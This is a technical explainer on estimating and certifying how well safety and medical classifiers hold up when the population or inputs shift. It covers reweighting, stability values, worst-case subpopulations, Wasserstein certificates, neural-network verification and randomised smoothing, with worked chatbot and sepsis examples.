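If the share of other languages rises to π and each group's error rate stays the same, the overall error rate becomes 0.02 + 0.18π. It exceeds 10% when π is above 0.08/0.18, or about 44%. The 0.18 is the difference between the groups' error rates. If those rates were equal, changing the mix would not affect the overall rate. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a similar bound for any number of groups, based on how far the shares move and the range of the groups' error rates.

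The same calculation works case by case. Each test case gets a weight w, which is its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one:

new error rate = average of w · (1 if the verdict is wrong, 0 if it is right)

When 44% of messages are non-English, each of them has a weight of 0.444/0.1, or 4.4, and each English message has a weight of 0.62. Large weights make the estimate less precise. In a test set of 1,000 messages, the result would depend mostly on the 100 non-English ones. The standard error would triple from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 10% would run from about 6.5% to 13.5%.

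Sometimes an evaluator knows only a few averages for the new population, such as the mean age of a hospital's patients. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) reweight the original data as little as possible to match those averages. They tested this on data from a job-training programme that appeared to raise earnings by $1,637 in one part of the data and lower them by $848 in the rest. Using data mainly from the second part, they estimated the effect in the first. Matching average age, education and previous earnings brought the estimate closer to the truth than using the data unweighted.

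Reweighting cannot make up for cases that are absent from the test set. If the test set contains no messages in Japanese, it cannot be used to estimate the error rate on Japanese, and the formula would divide by zero. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example of events that occur in an intensive care unit but never in an emergency department. Very rare cases cause similar trouble. Gupta and Rothenhäusler used data on red wines, plus a few white ones, to estimate how chemical properties relate to the quality of white wines. When they added the fewest white wines, reweighting hardly improved the estimate for density.

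Reweighting also fails if cases with the same weight are too different from each other. For example, reweighting the Epic sepsis alarm's results by disease status alone would greatly underestimate its precision among younger patients. A change in how a hospital records its data also causes problems, because the old cases would look different in the new system. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested combinations of population and recording changes and found that simulating both generally gave better estimates of performance than reweighting.

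Unlabelled data from the new population do not always help either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's performance without labels and found that they fail when the groups that change in size are combinations of categories and attributes with a strong spurious correlation between them.

### How large a shift the classifier can take

The 44% in the example answers a useful question: how far must the population change before the error rate becomes unacceptable? To compare such answers across variables, evaluators need a common measure of distance between populations. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical populations and grows as they diverge:

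KL = Σ q · ln(q/p) = 0.444 · ln(0.444/0.1) + 0.556 · ln(0.556/0.9) ≈ 0.395

Gupta and Rothenhäusler convert the smallest sufficient shift to a number between 0 and 1, the s-value or stability value:

s = max e^(−KL(P‖P₀)), over all populations P for which θ(P) = 0

Here P₀ is the original population and θ is any quantity whose sign matters. In the example, θ is the error rate minus 10%, and s is e^(−0.395), or about 0.67. A value of s near 1 means a tiny shift can cross the limit, and 0 means no reweighting of the data can cross it.

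The maximum runs over infinitely many populations, but for an average the problem reduces to a search for one number, λ:

s = min over λ of E[e^(λZ)]

Z is the amount by which each case exceeds the limit, so it is 0.9 for a wrong verdict and −0.1 for a right one. In the worst population, each case has a weight proportional to e^(λZ).

Without any restriction, this formula gives 0.96 for the example, which looks much more alarming than 0.67. The value is higher because the worst population can now select misclassified messages one by one, whatever their language. It depends only on the 3.8% and the 10%, so it would be the same for every classifier with that error rate and would add no information beyond the error rate itself.

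The version for one variable avoids this. It lets the distribution of a chosen variable E change but keeps everything else the same for each value of E:

s_E = min over λ of E[e^(λ·E[Z|E])]

If E is the language, Z averages −0.08 for English and 0.10 for other languages. The formula becomes the minimum over λ of 0.9e^(−0.08λ) + 0.1e^(0.10λ), which is 0.67 at λ ≈ 11.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler demonstrated the difference on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same regression slope and p-value but look very different when plotted. The unrestricted s-values for the slope were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. When only the explanatory variable could shift, the first dataset's s-value fell to 0 and the second's stayed at 0.63. The points in the second dataset follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

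They suggest, from experience, treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. By that rule the chatbot classifier is unstable, even though the share of other languages would have to more than quadruple. A fixed cutoff is hard to defend because KL divergence adds up across independent features. For normally distributed features, a divergence of 0.395 could come from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations in one feature's average or of 0.11 in each of 66 features' averages.

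In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) applied the same idea to classifiers. They used survey data from 2015 to predict whether people on low incomes had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed ten core variables to shift, including health status and working hours, and calculated the smallest KL divergence that would raise the error rate to 44%, about three times its normal level. Then they tested the classifiers on data from later years, up to 2018. The s-values below are calculated from their divergences.

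| Classifier | Error in 2015 | Smallest KL divergence | s-value | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.53 | Much worse |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.49 | Stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.38 | Stable |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015, but they were the least stable of the three classifiers and the only one to deteriorate badly. They relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a great deal over the years. But the stability measure was not precise enough to rank all three classifiers. The random forest held up about as well as logistic regression, even though its stability value was much closer to that of the boosted trees. All three classifiers would have passed the cutoff of 0.6.

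*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that this approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose the size of the shift in advance. A hospital can more easily state the error rate it would tolerate than a plausible KL divergence.

### The worst subpopulation

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead fix a size and find the subpopulation of that size with the highest error. If chosen by language, the worst 22.5% of the chatbot's messages would be all the non-English messages (10% of the total) plus enough English ones to make up the rest. Non-English messages would make up 44% of this subpopulation, so its error rate would be 10%.

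Their main contribution is to let the evaluator say which part of the distribution may change. Suppose a hospital starts ordering a blood test for more patients. The patients themselves have not changed, so a worst case made up of much older patients would answer the wrong question. The evaluator therefore divides the variables into those that must keep their distribution, Z, and those that may shift for given values of Z, called W. Here Z would be demographics and disease status, and W would be whether a doctor ordered the test. For a subpopulation of size 1 − α,

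worst-case error = max over h of E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), where E[h | Z] = 1 − α

The function μ is the expected error for each combination of W and Z, and h is the share of those cases to include. The condition on the right requires the subpopulation to include the same share of every kind of patient. Within each kind, the method adds cases from the highest expected error down until it reaches that share.

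In practice μ is unknown, so another model has to estimate it. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit that model on one part of the data, apply it to another, and correct for its errors, which lets them calculate confidence intervals. The intervals widen as the subpopulation shrinks.

One test of the method used a sepsis classifier built from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital and evaluated it on 10,000 other patients. This hospital ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation containing 39% of patients also had a test rate of 23%. The classifier's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was lower than at the first.

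The close match is encouraging because the estimate used no data from the second hospital. But it may be partly luck, since this is a single comparison and a worst-case estimate should usually be worse than what actually happens. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 97.9% accurate. An evaluator should run the analysis separately for missed cases and false alarms.

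In the worst subpopulations the method found, test orders had little connection with sepsis, so the classifier would do worse in hospitals where doctors test nearly everyone. A second classifier, trained to be stable under changes in how doctors order tests, did significantly better than the first on the worst subpopulations that made up 10% or less of the population.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a related method for subpopulations defined by any combination of chosen attributes, so evaluators do not have to think of groups such as older women with diabetes in advance.

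### Parametric robustness sets

The worst subpopulation can be very unlike anything a hospital would produce. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulation in which half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. In the worst 20% subpopulation, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. This is possible because tested healthy patients and untested sick patients together make up 27% of all patients.

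Their alternative describes the shift by a formula with a few parameters. If η is the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a given kind of patient, a general change in testing adds the same δ for everyone:

P(test | age, disease) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η + δ)))

The evaluator limits δ to a plausible range and takes the worst case within it as the result. Separate parameters for sick and healthy patients allow more complex changes, and the evaluator limits how far the two may differ.

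In the simulation, δ ranged from −2 to 2. The worst shift was the largest drop in testing, which reduced the share of patients tested from 50% to 16%. A small increase in testing slightly improved the predictions, because more patients had a result for the classifier to use, but a large increase made the predictions worse.

Reweighting can estimate the loss for any single δ, but with many parameters it is hard to search for the worst combination. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original population by a quadratic function. For one parameter it is

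loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g · δ + ½ · H · δ²

The slope g is the average covariance between the loss and the shifting variable W among cases with the same Z. If the classifier makes more errors on tested patients than on similar untested ones, g is positive and more testing increases the loss. The curvature H is the same kind of covariance, but with the squared deviation of W from its expected value in place of W.

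The chatbot example has only one variable, so both terms are easy to calculate. With 10% of messages in other languages and a gap of 0.18 in error rates, g = 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.18 = 0.0162 and H = 0.8 · g = 0.0130. For δ = 0.5, which raises the share of other languages to 15.5%, the approximation gives an error rate of 4.77%, and the true rate is 4.79%. For the shift to 44%, where δ = 1.97, it gives 9.5%, and the true rate is 10%.

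Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces. They used 31 parameters to shift the frequencies of attributes such as baldness and lipstick, limited the combined size of those parameters, and searched for the worst shift in 100 simulated test sets.

| | Quadratic approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in accuracy under the shift found | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
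| Average error in predicting the new accuracy | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Time per search | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found a more harmful shift than reweighting did in 96 of the 100 test sets. Reweighting did worse because its search tended to select shifts for which it happened to underestimate accuracy. On average, it predicted an accuracy of 82.1% for the shifts it selected, but the true accuracy was 88.9%. For shifts selected by the approximation, the two methods' estimates were about equally accurate. Reweighting is therefore a reasonable way to evaluate a given shift, but an evaluator who uses it to search for the worst shift should check the result on fresh data.

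### Whether worst cases are plausible

A common objection to all of these methods is that the worst case may never occur, so a developer who prepares for it could reject a good classifier or give up useful features. For example, a sepsis classifier that ignores all test orders would be unaffected by changes in testing, but it would lose information that helps in most hospitals.

The usual reply is that the evaluator decides which variables may shift and how far. This answers much of the objection, as the difference between 0.96 and 0.67 in the chatbot example shows, but it makes the result depend on the evaluator's judgement. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out an important real change, the worst case will be too optimistic and create false confidence. Their method also requires a record of the variables that shift, so an evaluator who did not record the language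 of messages cannot test for a change in it.

Past differences between hospitals or years can guide how large a shift to consider. The test rates of 11% and 23% in the sepsis study are 0.88 apart in log-odds, so the simulation's range of −2 to 2 is wide by comparison. The KL divergence between the two rates is only 0.058, which corresponds to a stability value of 0.94. The shift that brings the chatbot classifier to 10% error has nearly seven times that divergence.

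Log-odds also help to compare shifts in common and rare events. Thams and colleagues point out that adding ten percentage points may be reasonable for a probability of 60% but not for one of 0.01%. The change in log-odds that raises 60% to 70% would raise 0.01% to only about 0.016%.

A high error rate in one group can be hard to interpret, even when the shifts are plausible. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients. For example, if the symptoms of sepsis are less clear in older patients, those patients may have the highest error rate under any classifier. None of the training methods the study compared consistently improved performance for the worst group, and small groups made the estimates imprecise.

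### Total variation

The methods described so far give estimates, which can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative or the search misses the worst population. A bound that holds for every population within a stated distance makes the search unnecessary.

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations P and Q assign to the same set of cases:

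TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |q − p|

Now let A be the set of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. Then P(A) is the old error rate, Q(A) is the new one, and the definition immediately gives

new error rate ≤ old error rate + TV(P, Q)

In the chatbot example, the shift to 44% has a total variation distance of 0.344, so the bound on the error rate is 0.038 + 0.344, or 38%. The true rate is 10%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where the classifier gets every added message wrong and got every removed message right. If the error rates within the groups are known and stay fixed, multiplying the distance by the gap between them gives the exact rise, 0.344 · 0.18 = 0.062.

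Total variation can give a useless bound when a shift changes the feature values themselves. Suppose a thermometer records temperatures to a tenth of a degree, and a new one adds 0.05 °C to every reading. The old and new values never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even though the change is tiny. The KL divergence is infinite for the same reason.

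### Measuring how far cases move

The Wasserstein distance solves this problem. It is the average distance that cases have to move to turn one population into the other, so for the new thermometer it is just 0.05 °C.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines moving cases with reweighting them. The method searches for the change with the smallest total penalty that produces an unacceptable error rate. The penalty for moving a case grows with distance, and changing its weight also carries a penalty. If the penalty for moving is infinite, only the weights can change and the method becomes a stability measure like that of Namkoong and colleagues. If the penalty for reweighting is infinite, the total depends on how far each case is from a change of verdict.

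In tests on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, training on deliberately altered inputs made a network more stable when the cases' input values changed, while giving extra weight to badly predicted cases helped more when the mix of cases changed. A test of one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other.

The method can also shift one feature at a time. In the income data, the networks were especially sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. In a further check, accuracy was 72% for the racial group with the worst results, compared with 82% overall.

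### A certificate for Wasserstein shifts

To turn the Wasserstein distance into a guarantee, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, add random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Other researchers use this technique, called smoothing, to prove that the verdict on a single input cannot change. Kumar and colleagues use it to prove a limit on the loss of accuracy across a whole population:

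accuracy on the new population ≥ accuracy on the old population − ψ(ε)

Here ε is the Wasserstein distance and ψ is a function that depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function from statistics. The argument starts with two versions of the same input at a distance d from each other. Once noise is added, each becomes a cloud of possible inputs, and the total variation distance between the clouds is ψ(d). By the earlier bound, the model's chance of a correct verdict can differ by at most ψ(d) between the two versions.

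If the cases of the old population can be paired with those of the new one so that the average distance d within pairs is at most ε, the loss of accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. Because ψ rises more and more slowly as d grows, that average cannot exceed ψ(ε), even if some cases move much farther than others.

A shift of 0.1σ can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, a shift of 0.25σ by at most 10, and a shift of σ by at most 38. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify even without a shift.

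Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their best reported certified accuracy under changes in colour balance is 87.1%, however large the change. They used noise that picks one of the three colour channels at random. Changing the colour balance multiplies each channel by a constant, and rescaling the image to its maximum brightness probably removes that constant. The guarantee covers only changes in colour balance, so a blurred photograph could still fool the model.

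The method would be harder to apply to embeddings. σ would have to be 10% of the embedding's length in every coordinate to limit the loss to 4 points for the 1% shifts that Khatri measured between batch sizes. The noise would then be 6.4 times as long as the embedding in 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe responds only to the part of the noise along its weights, but that part would still be ten times as large as the shift itself.

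When dangerous cases are rare, a classifier can also stay within a limit on lost overall accuracy while missing all of them. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a 4-point drop in accuracy could mean that the classifier misses every one of them. The proof works for any group of cases with the same label, so an evaluator can certify the true positive rate by applying the proof to the dangerous cases alone, with an ε for how far those cases may move.

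*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) extends such guarantees to a model that serves a network of separate clients, such as hospitals, and bounds its performance on a different network. The bounds held in the paper's experiments. The paper also proves that, with enough clients and data, an adversary could choose a shift that lowers performance exactly to the bound.

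*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the loss under a shift without using noise. It multiplies the Wasserstein distance by a proven limit on how quickly the model's loss can change as the input changes, then adds the result to the original loss. Kumar and colleagues avoided this approach because the limit becomes extremely large for deep networks, and the 2026 paper does not assume that its limits are tight. The bound also requires a loss that changes gradually, but a classifier's verdict flips all at once. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the resulting mismatch between the worst-case error rate and the smoother losses developers use in its place.

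None of these guarantees tells an evaluator how large ε will be, so the evaluator still has to measure it.

### When the labels change their meaning

All of these methods compare the classifier's verdicts with the old labels, so they do not cover changes in what counts as dangerous. Kumar and colleagues and Blanchet and colleagues treat a case with a different label as infinitely far from the original, so no finite shift can include such a change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* explicitly assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same.

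Suppose the chatbot company rewrites its content rules, and the right verdict changes for 15% of messages. The messages stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs is zero. Yet if the classifier used to get all of that 15% right, its error rate will rise from 3.8% to 18.8%.

The total variation bound still holds here if the distance is measured over inputs and labels together. But to learn that 15% of the labels have changed, the evaluator must have people judge messages under the new rules. Those judgements also measure the new error rate directly, so the bound is unnecessary. With a random sample of 400 relabelled messages, the evaluator could estimate the 18.8% error rate to within about 4 percentage points.

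## Proving that a verdict cannot change within a region

Testing can reveal label flips, but ruling them out requires a certificate, which consists of a set of inputs, a property, and a proof that every input in the set has that property. For a safety classifier, the set is usually a region around one known input, and the property is that the verdict stays the same throughout the region. By contrast, the guarantees on average accuracy described earlier allow some verdicts to change.

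A certificate does not show that the verdict is right. If a classifier misses an attack, a certificate around that attack proves that the classifier also misses every variant in the certified region.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The three-feature example from the sensitivity analysis has a logit of 0.38 and weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4, and it flags an input if the logit is above 0. Suppose every feature may move by up to ε in either direction. The logit falls fastest when each feature moves against the sign of its weight, so

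worst logit = 0.38 − ε · (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.38 − 2.4ε

If each feature can change by up to ε = 0.15, the worst logit is 0.02, so no combination of changes can flip the verdict. For ε = 0.20 the worst logit is −0.10, and the calculation also gives a change that flips the verdict, which moves the features from 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The verdict cannot flip as long as ε is below 0.38/2.4, or about 0.158.

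If the region is a ball instead of a box, the limit is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector:

radius = 0.38 / √(1.2² + 0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.254

Neither certificate implies the other. The corners of the largest certified box are 0.274 from the input, outside the ball, while the ball extends further than the box along each axis. The evaluator should choose the shape that fits the expected shift. A box suits sensors with separate error limits, and its sides can differ in length.

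Both shapes require a hard limit on the change. If a thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 45% of its readings are within 0.15 of the true value, and the box certificate does not cover the other 55%.

A certificate also has to cover shifts in the worst direction, which are rare in ordinary drift. In 4,096 dimensions, only about 1% of a random shift affects the logit, so a random shift would typically have to be about 80 times as long as the certified radius to flip the verdict. Failing to certify a given radius is therefore weak evidence that real drift of that size would do harm.

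The set can also contain probability distributions rather than inputs. *Robustness quantification* (2025) keeps the input fixed and measures how much the distribution behind a classifier can change before the prediction for that input changes. The method was at first limited to certain kinds of model or feature. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) extended it to any classifier that outputs probabilities and found that their measure separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

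### Intervals in a neural network

Most neural networks alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. The most common nonlinear step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A small network with two features and two ReLUs shows why proofs become harder:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

logit = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the logit is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose each feature may move by 0.2. Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

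| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Logit | −0.3 | 1.0 |

The lower bound of −0.3 is negative, so intervals give no certificate, even though the lowest logit in the box is 0.1 and no input there flips the verdict. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.8. Intervals do not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x₁.

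This loss accumulates with depth. For example, each layer of a network might only rotate two numbers by 45°. Rotation preserves distances, so the set of possible values never grows. But the smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, and each layer starts from the previous layer's box. After ten layers, the bounds are 32 times as wide as necessary.

### Tighter bounds and case splitting

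A tighter method tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. One widely used version, the zonotope, represents every value in a layer as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, so contributions from the same input can cancel. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the procedure. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, but nonlinear layers require a linear approximation and a bound on its error.

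ReLUs cause error only if their input can be either positive or negative. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls the others stable, and they behave like ordinary linear functions over the region. In the example, h₁ is stable and h₂ is not. Over the range from −0.3 to 0.5, h₂ never rises above the straight line through its end points:

h₂ ≤ 0.625 · (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875

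Substituting this line into the logit gives a lower bound of 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.6875, which is −0.05 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3. This is much closer to zero than −0.3, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that the verdict cannot change.

An exact method splits the region into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the logit equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and the logit equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. The logit is positive in both cases, which proves that the verdict cannot change.

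| Method | Lower bound for changes of 0.2 | Largest change certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.30 | 0.125 |
| Straight-line bound | −0.05 | 0.183 |
| Case splitting | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All three methods are sound, meaning they never certify a region that contains a flip. Only case splitting is complete, meaning it always finds either a proof or a counterexample with enough time. An incomplete method may return "unknown" even when a proof exists.

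Even the looser methods can trade precision for speed. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of shared variables in a zonotope saves computation but widens the bounds. The textbook also describes a theoretical result that a network can be replaced by a similar one that intervals can verify, although the replacement is likely to be exponentially large.

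### Aircraft collision avoidance

Case splitting can require a lot of computation because each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 unstable ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a solver can avoid most of these cases. They tested it on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

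The system reads the distance, angle, heading and speeds of two aircraft and reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to one side. Its original lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so the developers replaced it with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory between the simulated points.

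Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated rule. It starts with values that may violate some of the network's equations and repairs the violations one at a time, using an extension of the standard algorithm for linear programming. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after several repairs of that ReLU have failed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the others. If every case leads to a contradiction, no input breaks the rule.

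Two of the rules state that the system never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, under specified conditions. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 8 hours for one rule and 3.5 hours for the other. Proving a rule about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the attempts on four more timed out. For another rule, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

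Katz and colleagues also certified boxes around single inputs. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds when each feature could move by 0.01 and 4 hours when it could move by 0.1, because more ReLUs become unstable in a larger region. For another input, Reluplex proved that no flip exists within 0.025 but found one within 0.05.

Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs could be wrong. Katz and colleagues check for rounding errors but state that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

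### What current tools can verify

Verifying these networks was difficult in 2017 but is now routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave tools 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and rule. Three tools solved all of them, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

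The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Its results show how far exact verification now reaches:

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers reading embeddings | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
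| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their tasks remained unsolved. Transformers use multiplications and other nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Guard models are also transformers, and one with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as those in the competition.

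Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but this is weak evidence that it outperformed the winner. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the tasks, had removed most of those with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. Act gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

Incomplete methods can miss many proofs. SuperSimple, an entry that uses straight-line bounds without case splitting, found 120 of the 121 available proofs on the malware classifiers but only 161 of 418 on the sentence classifiers. An "unknown" result from such a tool may therefore be due more to the tool's limits than to the classifier.

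The reliability of a certificate also depends on the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is also still a problem, because an input very close to the threshold can stop being a counterexample when a different program runs the same network.

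Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. Among the image classifiers trained this way that Ladner and colleagues list, one trained for changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's range classified 83.5% of images correctly and had certificates for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and had certificates for 35.5%.

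Work on language models has so far covered only small models and tiny regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2 (124 million parameters) keeps the same most likely next word when its internal numbers change. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the samples. With a smaller safety factor it certified 54%, but tests showed that some of those certificates were false. The larger factor removed the false certificates found in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

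### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would get that verdict, a classifier with two classes cannot change its majority verdict within

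radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

The proof uses the classifier that would lose its majority fastest as the input moves. Among all classifiers with the same p, this is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. Moving the input by a distance r reduces its share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and any other classifier with the same p keeps at least that share. In the example, this share is 68% at r = 0.2 and reaches 50% at r = 0.32.

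For a linear classifier, smoothing gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the three-feature example with σ = 0.25, the noise leaves the verdict unchanged 84.5% of the time, and the formula gives the same radius as before, 0.254. Smoothing a linear probe's own inputs is unnecessary, because dividing the margin by the length of the weights gives the same distance with almost no computation. Smoothing is useful for large nonlinear networks, since it works for any classifier that evaluators can run.

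Its main drawback is the computation needed to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on one graphics processor for a standard image network. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all the copies get the same verdict, 100 copies can certify at most 1.5σ at that confidence, and 100,000 copies at most 3.8σ.

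The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that version and do several runs for every real input. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies. Their method gave no answer when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. A safety system would need a rule for such cases. The majority vote can also change the true and false positive rates, so the evaluator has to measure them again.

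More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the input. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and chose the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy without a certificate | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

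These radii are small for a photograph. A change of length 1.0 could move a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or change 1,000 values by 3% of their range each.

Noise of equal size in every direction certifies a round ball, which fits badly if some features can shift much more than others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both variants that certify other shapes and results that show the method's limits.

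### What a region means for text

Most points near a sentence's embedding do not correspond to any sentence, whereas an image with slightly changed pixels is still an image. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap. A verifier may prove that a verdict is constant throughout a small ball around the embedding, but if the ball contains no other sentence, the proof does not show how the classifier handles rewording.

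In the typing tests described earlier, misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a short question turned the last token's embedding by 44°. A ball that contains the misspelled version must have a radius of about three quarters of the embedding's length. But different prompts in the same tests were only 34.6° apart on average, so a ball that large would probably include unrelated questions, some of which might deserve a different verdict.

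Word-substitution sets start from text instead. The evaluator lists acceptable replacements for each word, and the set contains every message they can produce. Anyone can read these messages and check whether they mean the same thing. The set grows quickly, since ten words with five replacements each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, messages.

If a classifier added up a separate contribution from each word, the worst message would use the lowest contribution at every position, and the evaluator would need only 60 values. In a language model, each token's embedding also depends on the words around it, so the verifier has to bound all the combinations, and the bounds loosen from layer to layer as they do in other networks. The certificate also covers only listed replacements, so it excludes new sentence structures and any slang that the evaluator did not think of.

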